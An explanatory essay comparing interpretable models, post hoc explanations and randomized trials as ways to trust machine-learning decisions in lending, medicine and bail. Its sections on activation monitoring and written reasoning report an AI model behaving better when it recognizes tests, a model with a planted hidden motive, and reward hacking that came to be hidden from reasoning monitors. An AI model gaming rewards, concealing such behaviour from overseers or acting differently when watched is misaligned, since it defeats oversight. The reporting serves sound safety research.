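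$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_{12}(x_1,x_2).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of default, $b$ is a starting value, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are curves that anyone can plot and inspect. A curve can fit the default rates for low, medium and high debts that a straight line got wrong in an earlier example. The last term is for two inputs whose effects depend on each other, as with the applicant whose high card balances and new job together added no more risk than either did alone. An additive model that worked in percentage points would show this as 6 points for each and minus 6 for anyone with both.

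Reading a model is a good way to catch a shortcut. Anyone who looks at the weights of the lender's first model will see that a second phone number counts for more than heavy debts, and can ask the staff why. A reader can also calculate how much an applicant would gain by faking an input, and list the inputs to watch if the economy changes. But the reader has to recognize a bad pattern. Doctors noticed the asthma rule in the pneumonia data because they knew it was medically absurd, and they would probably miss a spurious pattern that sounded sensible. Larger models are also harder to read, since few people can keep 200 curves in mind at once.

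In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) argues that readable models should be used for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. Rudin would allow a black box for such a decision only if its user proves that no readable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later review, predicts that this rule would keep black boxes out of nearly all high-stakes decisions.

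Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the tool at the center of the dispute over fairness in Florida. A list of three rules, based on a person's age and past crimes, predicts rearrest about as accurately. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get each one wrong 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%,$$

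compared with 2% for a form with two entries. Most of these mistakes would hardly change the score, but Rudin writes that some have determined bail decisions. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to take into account separately. A judge who could read the formula would know that, and Rudin suspects that many don't. Companies have little reason to offer the simple version, because nobody would pay much for three rules.

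Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate for tables of meaningful inputs, such as age or income. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved accuracy much more than the choice of method did. The additive model that Caruana's team fitted to the pneumonia records also did about as well as more complicated methods.

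Much of this evidence comes from people who develop readable models, and it shows only that the loss is often small. In the large British lending study described earlier, machine learning predicted better than traditional scorecards. A difference of one percentage point might matter to a lender that makes 100,000 loans a year, since it amounts to 1,000 loans. Still, the burden of proof that Rudin proposes seems reasonable for parole and lending, where the inputs are mostly tables and the comparison is easy to make.

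Interpretable models are harder to build for images and text because a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin thinks designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports no sign that such designs will become cheap enough for the most capable models. Nobody can currently offer a hospital an interpretable model that drafts nurses' notes.

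### Explanations added afterwards

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a trained model's answer. One such method, Shapley values, can supply reasons for a refused loan. For example, the lender's first model gives a 99% risk of default to an applicant with a second phone number (weight 2.94) and heavy debts (weight 1.73).

The simplest attribution score is the gradient, which is how fast the prediction would change if an input changed slightly. For this model it equals $p(1-p)\,w_j$, or 0.027 for the phone field and 0.016 for the debts. Both numbers are tiny because the model is so confident that a slight change makes almost no difference, even though these inputs are the only reason for its confidence. A method called integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting from a neutral applicant, with both inputs at 0 and a risk of 50%. It moves gradually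 to the real applicant and adds up the effect of each input on the way:

$$A_j = x_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j}(\alpha x)\,d\alpha.$$

The phone field accounts for 31 percentage points of the rise from 50% to 99%, and the debts account for the other 18. A loan officer who saw these scores would have good reason to be suspicious of the phone field.

For a photograph, the same calculation gives a score to every pixel, and software displays the scores as a heat map. Someone then has to notice a bright patch and realize that this part of the photograph shouldn't affect the model's output. If the photograph doesn't contain the cue that the model wrongly relies on, there may be no such patch.

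Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know about it. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. For example, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other pictures switched more than 85% of them to the class paired with the cue. For models trained without the planted cue, that figure was below 10%.

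The team tested heat maps, scores for how much a model uses a user-defined concept, and lists of the training pictures that most influenced an answer. Heat maps and concept scores could confirm that a model relied on a tag or stripes if the user already suspected that cue and tested pictures containing it, but they were less effective for the blur. When the user didn't know the cue and had only ordinary pictures, none of the methods could reliably distinguish a model with a shortcut from one without. Heat maps also raised false alarms by highlighting the cue even when the model ignored it. This may be because the maps tend to highlight edges, as Rudin notes, and a tag has sharp edges.

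In a second experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Concept scores were the only type of explanation that gave useful help, and only when participants had been warned about possible cues and the cue was visible. A radiologist might do better with X-rays than these participants did with dogs, but expertise is less likely to help with something as subtle as a background blur.

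*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It argues that earlier measures were hard to interpret and to compare across methods, and finds that explanations often contain information about an unknown shortcut, though usually in a form that people can't see. A program might therefore learn to use explanations to warn that a model relies on a shortcut, but someone would still have to work out what the shortcut was.

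Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for chance. Meloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error, and testing it against alternatives. At a minimum, anyone who uses a heat map could make another one from an untrained network and check that it looks different.

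Some methods explain a model by fitting a simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects that an imitation can match the model's answers while using different inputs. For the lender that judged applicants by trade, phone model and shop, the rule "refuse men" would match 89.6% of the model's decisions, although sex was not one of the model's inputs. The rule is false as a description of the computation, but it comes closer than the true formula to explaining why the formula works, because the shop predicted default only as a proxy for sex. An explanation can therefore be wrong about the model but informative about the world, which is another reason to say which one it is meant to explain.

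Attribution offers little protection against adversarial inputs or changing targets. A heat map can show where a model is sensitive, but it doesn't make the model any safer, and attackers use much the same gradient to decide which pixels to change. The heat map also describes the model's current behavior, not how long the patterns behind it will last. Explanations can also go out of date when somebody updates the model, as the fraud detectors in Ozechi's study showed.

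### Changing one thing and watching the answer

Counterfactual testing changes one part of an input and compares the model's answers. It requires no access to the model's weights, so it also works on a model that a company rents. For example, the lender's first model predicts a 77% risk for an applicant who has a second phone number and light debts. Deleting the phone number lowers the risk to 1%. Changing the debts from light to heavy raises it to 99%, but the lender would already refuse the applicant at 77%. These two edits show that the phone number controls this decision. The tests that replaced a patient's gender or left out the medical images used the same method.

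These edits show what causes the model's answer, but not what causes the outcome. If the lender lowers the debts on an application and the predicted risk falls, the lender has learned how the model uses debts, but not whether paying off those debts would make this borrower more likely to repay the loan.

Knowing what to change is harder. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this step for models that classify text. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might be shortcuts, such as "the second sentence contains a negative word". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern without changing the meaning, and the program measures how much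 the classifier's output changes.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried UNMASK on a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers already knew that models take shortcuts on this task, treating shared words as a sign that the second sentence follows and negative words as a sign of contradiction. UNMASK found both patterns without anyone describing them. Of UNMASK's ten candidate patterns, the edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on six.

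The candidate that failed on both models applied when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". The odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high in those cases, yet removing the pattern barely affected either model. A strong correlation in the training data therefore doesn't prove that a model uses it, and a team that only searched its data for correlations would have wrongly concluded that the models relied on this one.

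UNMASK also passed a test in which it was supposed to find nothing. In film reviews, words such as "wonderful" predict a positive label because they express the opinion the model has to judge. When UNMASK replaced such words without changing the opinion, the model's answers hardly changed, and UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 candidates it could test. This was a single run on one type of model, but it suggests that the method doesn't simply flag every word that predicts a label.

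The patterns can also help repair a model. On a test designed to expose reliance on shared words, the best repair raised BERT's accuracy from about 52%, barely better than guessing, to 65%. A model trained to detect abuse in online comments tended to misclassify those that mentioned certain groups of people. Ravuru and Srivastava used UNMASK's patterns to sort the comments into groups and retrained the model's last layer. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, similar to the 70.1% that earlier researchers got with hand-labeled groups.

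But UNMASK can test only the candidates that its language model proposes. Human annotators had marked eight identities in those comments, and the program's patterns covered all but "male" and "female", which a person would probably have tried first. It also can't detect a shortcut that can't be written as a true-or-false rule, such as a general writing style. In one dataset it proposed 95 patterns, and testing confirmed none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava can't tell whether that dataset contained no shortcuts or only ones that their rules can't express.

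In a check of 100 rewritten texts, the edits had made six labels wrong. If a text contained several suspicious patterns, the program usually removed them together, so its estimate of each pattern's effect may be too large. Testing every combination separately quickly becomes a lot of work. A model with 200 yes-or-no inputs has 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three.

Testers can also use counterfactual testing to look for adversarial examples, since an attack is a search for a small edit that changes the model's answer. If they find none, a different search might still succeed. They can also make edits that imitate a future change, such as a year in which many solvent people move house, but they have to think of that change before it happens.

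### Inside the network

Studying a network's internal activity might reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to test. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Individual numbers can be hard to interpret, in part because of superposition, the overlap between features that may also help attackers. Researchers have tried to separate the features with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. As Bereska and colleagues describe it, the second network rebuilds a list of activations $x$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$. It learns by minimizing

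$$\Big\|x - \sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes using many directions at once, so only a few of the strengths $z_i$ are large for any one input. Researchers then look at the texts or pictures that activate each direction and try to name it.

A team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed by the results. It had expected a classifier built from readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. The team still finds sparse autoencoders useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but says that near-complete reverse engineering feels "far out of reach". It now chooses a practical task first and tries the simplest method that might work.

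The team gives an example from Anthropic of how useful partial knowledge can be. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behavior fell to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted that direction during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%. This showed that the perfect score was misleading, even though the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of the model.

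Some researchers still pursue a full explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons can be understood without a second network to untangle them. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves had one main function, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A similar project at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

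Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as "one job". A neuron that responds to the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Even if the hypothesis is right, a lender that knew what each neuron responds to would still have to find out how thousands of them combine to refuse an applicant.

### Translating activity into words

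A newer approach uses a language model to describe activations in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a list of activations into a short text, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, on the theory that the text must contain much of the information in the activations if the second copy can recover them from it.

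Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a model that researchers had given a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Automated auditors had to identify the motive without seeing the data used to plant it. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the translations and less than 3% of the time with other tools. This is a big improvement, but most attempts still failed, and a motive behind dozens of habits may be easier to find than an ordinary shortcut.

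The translations also helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages. Readable weights would not have identified that data, because they show what a model learned but not which examples it learned that from.

However, nothing in the training rewards a translation for being true. The translations sometimes contain invented details, such as a white jacket that the original text did not mention. Researchers can check such details against the text, but they can't easily check a false statement about the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for repeated themes and tries to confirm them with other methods. The method also takes too much compute to cover every step of a long conversation, because it produces hundreds of words or word pieces for each list of activations.

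In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 3, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how networks work. The team now concentrates on safety research that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad behavior that a model doesn't mention and tracing its causes. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translation tools on models in use, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. This judgment carries some weight because the team helped develop them. The change in priorities also means that a company deploying somebody else's model is unlikely to get a complete explanation soon from one of the groups best placed to produce it.

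### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

These tools are still needed for the many models that now write out their reasoning before they answer, because that reasoning is itself an output, and training can change it without changing the behavior it describes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so a growing share of the reasoning may never appear in the text.

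Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, highlighted an example of reward hacking in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. In a small training run, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

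Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, reaching 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. A monitor that counted mentions would have shown a 10% drop, which would look like an improvement, even though total hacks rose by about a quarter and unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46.

In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The model's reasoning still mentioned most of its hacks. Written reasoning is therefore worth reading because it can show a developer where to look, but the absence of any mention of hacking is much less informative,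 especially if training has ever penalized such mentions.

### Computation, cause and limits

These methods mostly show how a model computes its output. A model that people can read directly shows the whole computation. Editing the inputs reliably shows how particular changes affect the output, while attribution scores and tools that examine the model's internals give partial accounts that need checking.

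These methods can narrow the search, so that the lender investigates one field instead of two hundred. But none of them can establish by itself why an input predicts the outcome, just as the lender could not tell from the scorecard why a change of address was worth a point. Establishing the reason requires knowledge from outside the model or an experiment on real borrowers.

Edits give the most direct evidence about a model's limits because they can create cases missing from the training data, but they cover only the cases someone tries. Knowing the cause can cover many more cases. A manager who sees the weight of 2.94 and asks the collections staff when they write down a second number can predict that the model will fail on new applicants before it has scored any of them.

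## Whether testing can replace understanding

A trial on new applicants would also have exposed the problem with the phone field, without anyone asking the collections staff about it. Many people think that if careful tests like this show that a model works, nobody needs to know why it works.

### The case for doing without explanations

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument for medicine in 2019. Besides aspirin, London cites lithium, which doctors have used to stabilize patients' moods for about half a century without knowing for certain how it works. Theories have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less extensive operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until a series of trials proved them wrong. Researchers stopped a large trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin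 A early because, among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements developed the disease and died more often. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although there was usually a theory of why they should work.

London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, people should judge a method by its performance in rigorous tests. A blanket preference for simpler models would then be a "lethal prejudice". If 10,000 people have a treatable cancer, a readable model that finds 88% of them misses 200 more people than an unexplained model that finds 90%. London also warns that readable models can lead people to mistake correlations for causes. A lender whose scorecard assigns a point for a change of address might advise customers not to move, even though staying wouldn't help them repay.

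People can't fully explain their own decisions either. Pande (2020), in *Why We Shouldn’t Fear AI in Healthcare*, points out that a doctor can name some of the data behind a diagnosis, but not every hunch and past experience that shaped it. Pande, a technology investor, thinks AI is more transparent because people can audit it. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because every copy of a model makes the same mistakes, while a hospital's doctors have different habits and make different ones.

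*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) offers a theory called computational reliabilism, under which people are justified in believing a model's results if the process behind them gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence for this can come from comparing the results with known solutions and experimental data, checking that they don't depend on arbitrary modeling choices, reviewing the system's record of success and failure, and asking experts. None of this requires anyone to follow the computation. The paper adds that a program meant to explain a model is usually opaque too, so users need some other reason to trust that program.

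Their theory covers what to believe but doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both can accept the prediction and are trying to keep the baby safe.

Some questions may have no short explanation. *A Plea for Inexplicability* (Weinberger, 2023) suggests that some models succeed because they pick up real patterns made of very many tiny relationships, too many for a person to untangle. Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions* reports Weinberger's earlier argument that making such a model simple enough for people to follow would defeat the purpose of using it. That may well be true of a model that predicts which book someone will buy next. But Weinberger also writes that a model's generalizations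 may not hold outside the model, and a lender opening a branch in another city needs generalizations that do. He adds that an explanation only has to be accurate enough for the task at hand. The staff who could explain the phone field didn't need a general theory of default to do so.

### How a trial differs from a benchmark

London's best evidence comes from randomized trials, and most models have passed a much weaker kind of test. In a trial, chance decides which patients get the drug, so the groups differ only by accident in everything else. The difference in their outcomes estimates

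$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)],$$

where $Y(1)$ is what would happen to a patient with the drug and $Y(0)$ is what would happen without it. This is the effect of using the drug. A benchmark estimates how often a model's answers match the outcomes of past cases, in which nobody acted on those answers. It doesn't measure the effect of using the model at all. A good benchmark score is more like a promising early result for a drug, and London notes that even among drugs that reach the last stage of trials, half fail.

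Drugs and models also differ in what happens after testing. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, a reply to Durán and Jongsma, that aspirin always works in the same way, while many algorithms change as they take in new information. Human bodies change slowly, but house prices or policing can change within a year. People can also design inputs to defeat a model, whereas nobody alters a patient to defeat a painkiller. The closest thing in medicine is bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics, and laboratories keep testing which of those drugs still work, so doctors don't rely on the original trials. A patient can also refuse a drug or stop taking it, but a prisoner in Louisiana can't refuse a TIGER score.

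### Trials of models in use

In a trial of a model, doctors see its output for randomly chosen patients, so the result depends on the doctors as well as the model.

A very accurate model can make no difference in practice. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes a trial of RISKINDEX, a machine-learning score for emergency patients. The score had an AUROC of 0.84 and ranked patients by risk at least as well as clinicians' intuition did. But it changed the treatment plan of only 1 of the 644 patients in the group where it was used, and admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in both groups. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, lists several reasons why an accurate model might not help. Its predictions may come too late, repeat what doctors already know, or set off too many alerts.

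Other trials have found large benefits. A Taiwanese team trained a neural network to estimate patients' risk of death by analyzing electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. It alerted doctors when a patient's score was in the top 5%. In a trial with nearly 16,000 patients, the alerts reduced deaths from all causes within 90 days, according to HCPLive (2024). *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives* puts the reduction at 31% among high-risk patients. The trial report, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, records that 0.2% of that group died of heart problems with the alerts and 2.4% without them. Because so few died of heart problems, the true reduction in those deaths could be anywhere from 44% to 99%.

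Nobody knows exactly how the alerts saved lives. The cardiologist Eric Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, calls this the trial's main limitation. Patients with an alert typically went to intensive care, and those who died did so from various causes, not only heart attacks. The trial is the best example for London's side, because more patients would probably have died if a hospital had insisted on an explanation before using the alerts.

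A trial summarized in NEJM Journal Watch randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use or not use a warning system that applied machine learning to nurses' notes. In the units that used it, 0.55% of patients died in the hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death per 250 admissions. Nurses' notes may partly reflect worries nurses already have, and an input like that can make a model look more useful than it is, as antibiotic orders did in Epic's sepsis model. The trial showed that the system was useful anyway, perhaps because it passed those worries on to doctors sooner.

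The largest of these trials tested AI in breast screening on 105,934 Swedish women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, with one in which AI selected the mammograms that needed a second reader and helped the radiologists spot cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. An earlier analysis found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

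The main outcome was the number of cancers found between screenings, including any that a mammogram had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the researchers had set out to show that AI was at most 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard. The figures don't yet show whether fewer women will die, or how many of the extra cancers found at screening would never have caused harm.

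Weaker study designs give impressive numbers that are harder to interpret. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* reports that the death rate among high-risk patients at 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced an AI warning score. The odds of death fell by 24%, but by only 18% after the researchers adjusted for risk. Part of the drop therefore came from differences between the earlier and later patients, and other changes at the hospitals could explain more of it.

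*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* compared patients whom doctors reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with patients they did not reassess or treat in that time. Cardiac arrests were about half as common in the first group. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before a doctor came, could have been counted as not reassessed, which would make prompt reassessment look more effective than it was. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends that researchers who can't randomize write down their ideal trial, then imitate it as closely as their records allow.

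### Whether judges do worse

Defenders of unexplained models often respond to criticism by asking how well humans do the same job. The best-known evidence comes from bail decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes a model trained to predict which defendants would break the rules if released before trial. As with parole, nobody can observe how the people who stayed in jail would have behaved.

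The researchers avoided much of this problem because cases were assigned to judges by chance, and some judges released more people than others. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800 of a similar 1,000. The records show how all 900 behaved, so the researchers can remove the 100 whom the model rates riskiest and compare the remaining 800 with the strict judge's 800. If 150 of the model's group miss court and 190 of the strict judge's group do, the model's selection was better, and nobody had to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. For defendants whom even lenient judges jailed, the researchers tested a range of assumptions.

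Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the results. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants of every risk level rather than concentrating on the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses. In simulations, following the model could cut crime, which here mostly meant missing court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their general habits without their inconsistency.

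Judges who see an algorithm's recommendation don't necessarily improve on it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The others did better, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that they seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

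The bail simulations assume that courts follow the model. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested what happens when a judge is free to ignore a score. The score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), combines age with facts about a person's criminal history. In 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomized whether the judge saw it. The judge could release a defendant on a signature or require cash bail.

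The trial also deals neatly with the missing outcomes. Let $D=1$ if the judge requires cash and $D=0$ otherwise, and let $Y=1$ if the defendant would offend after release on a signature. The judge's error rate is

$$\Pr(D=0,Y=1) + \Pr(D=1,Y=0) = \Pr(D=0,Y=1) + \Pr(Y=0) - \Pr(D=0,Y=0).$$

The records give every term on the right-hand side except $\Pr(Y=0)$, the share of all defendants who would stay out of trouble. Because the cases in which the judge saw the score were chosen at random, that share should be the same with and without the score, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other.

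The trial found no significant difference in the accuracy of the judge's decisions with and without the PSA's recommendation. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% after seeing it, and required cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way. Following the PSA automatically would have produced more errors than the judge made, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. The PSA is a simple points system that anyone can read, but only the trial could show that it didn't lead to better decisions in this case.

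The two bail studies are compatible. They tested different models in different courts, and one simulated judges always following the model while the other measured what a judge actually did. Some models far outperform some judges, and the New York study suggested the same for parole boards, but a state can't assume that the tool it has bought will do so.

### What a good test can still miss

A trial would catch many shortcuts that a benchmark misses, because a trial tests the model on the kind of cases it will be used for. But a shortcut can work at every trial site and fail later. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that learns to diagnose more serious cancer in patients who live in a zip code with a toxic factory. The diagnoses are right until the factory closes, and then they lead to unnecessary operations. Doctors are unlikely to notice, because a patient who has a harmless tumor removed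 appears to have been cured. Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomized trial would reveal the error, so the hospital would have to run another trial after the factory closed.

Rare failures are also hard to find. If a failure affects 1 patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 5% chance of including no affected patients. Testers can add unusual cases to the test set, but only ones they think of. A company can also stage the release, giving the model to a small share of users and then gradually to more. This can reveal failures that nobody thought of while exposing fewer people to them. It works well for obvious failures, such as an agent deleting a file, but badly for wrong answers that look right.

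Testing is weakest against attackers. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million. A test with 100,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing the weakness, but an attacker who automatically tries three million has a 95% chance of finding it. Testers can hire their own attackers, which helps, but later attackers may be more skilled, as they were with the published defences against prompt injection. Staged release doesn't help much, because an attacker can wait until everyone has the model. Understanding doesn't currently offer a complete defence either.

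Test results also go out of date, sometimes before they are published. The first women joined the Swedish screening trial in April 2021, and the main result appeared in January 2026. Software makers may release several new versions in that time, and each could behave differently.

A hospital could keep the trial going indefinitely by withholding the model's output for a small random share of patients. That would show whether the model still helps, even after the model and the patients have changed. But if the warning system based on nurses' notes kept saving one life per 250 admissions, withholding it for 5% of 60,000 admissions would lead to about 12 more deaths. Those 3,000 admissions would be barely enough to show that the system still worked.

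Some understanding of the system would make this monitoring more efficient. If a hospital knows that its warning system depends on what nurses write, it can retest the system when it changes the form they use, and test less often when nothing relevant has changed.

### The premise that divides the two sides

Both sides accept unexplained models for low-stakes uses, such as Zittrain's pizza recipes, and their views on high-stakes uses overlap more than it may seem. London wants hospitals to use a model only for tasks on which it has been validated, to compare it with existing practice in trials, and to keep checking it afterwards. Rudin makes an exception for tasks that no readable model does as well, which may include reading mammograms. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against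 black boxes that act on their own, but not against all unexplained medical AI.

Supporters and critics of relying on testing disagree about whether the people who deploy a model will notice that it has stopped working in time to prevent serious harm. If they do notice in time, an explanation adds little safety, and insisting on one may lead to deaths. Otherwise, the test describes conditions that may no longer exist, and knowing why the model worked is one of the few ways to get a warning.

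Whether testing can replace understanding depends on the use. Breast screening comes close to meeting London's conditions, since most missed cancers show up within a few years and hospitals can run large trials. Fraud detection may meet them too, if customers report stolen money quickly. Parole does not, because its labels arrive late or never, and no trial has tested whether Louisiana's rule prevents crime. London's argument rests on doctors' practice of running trials, so it gives the state no reason to trust the score without one.
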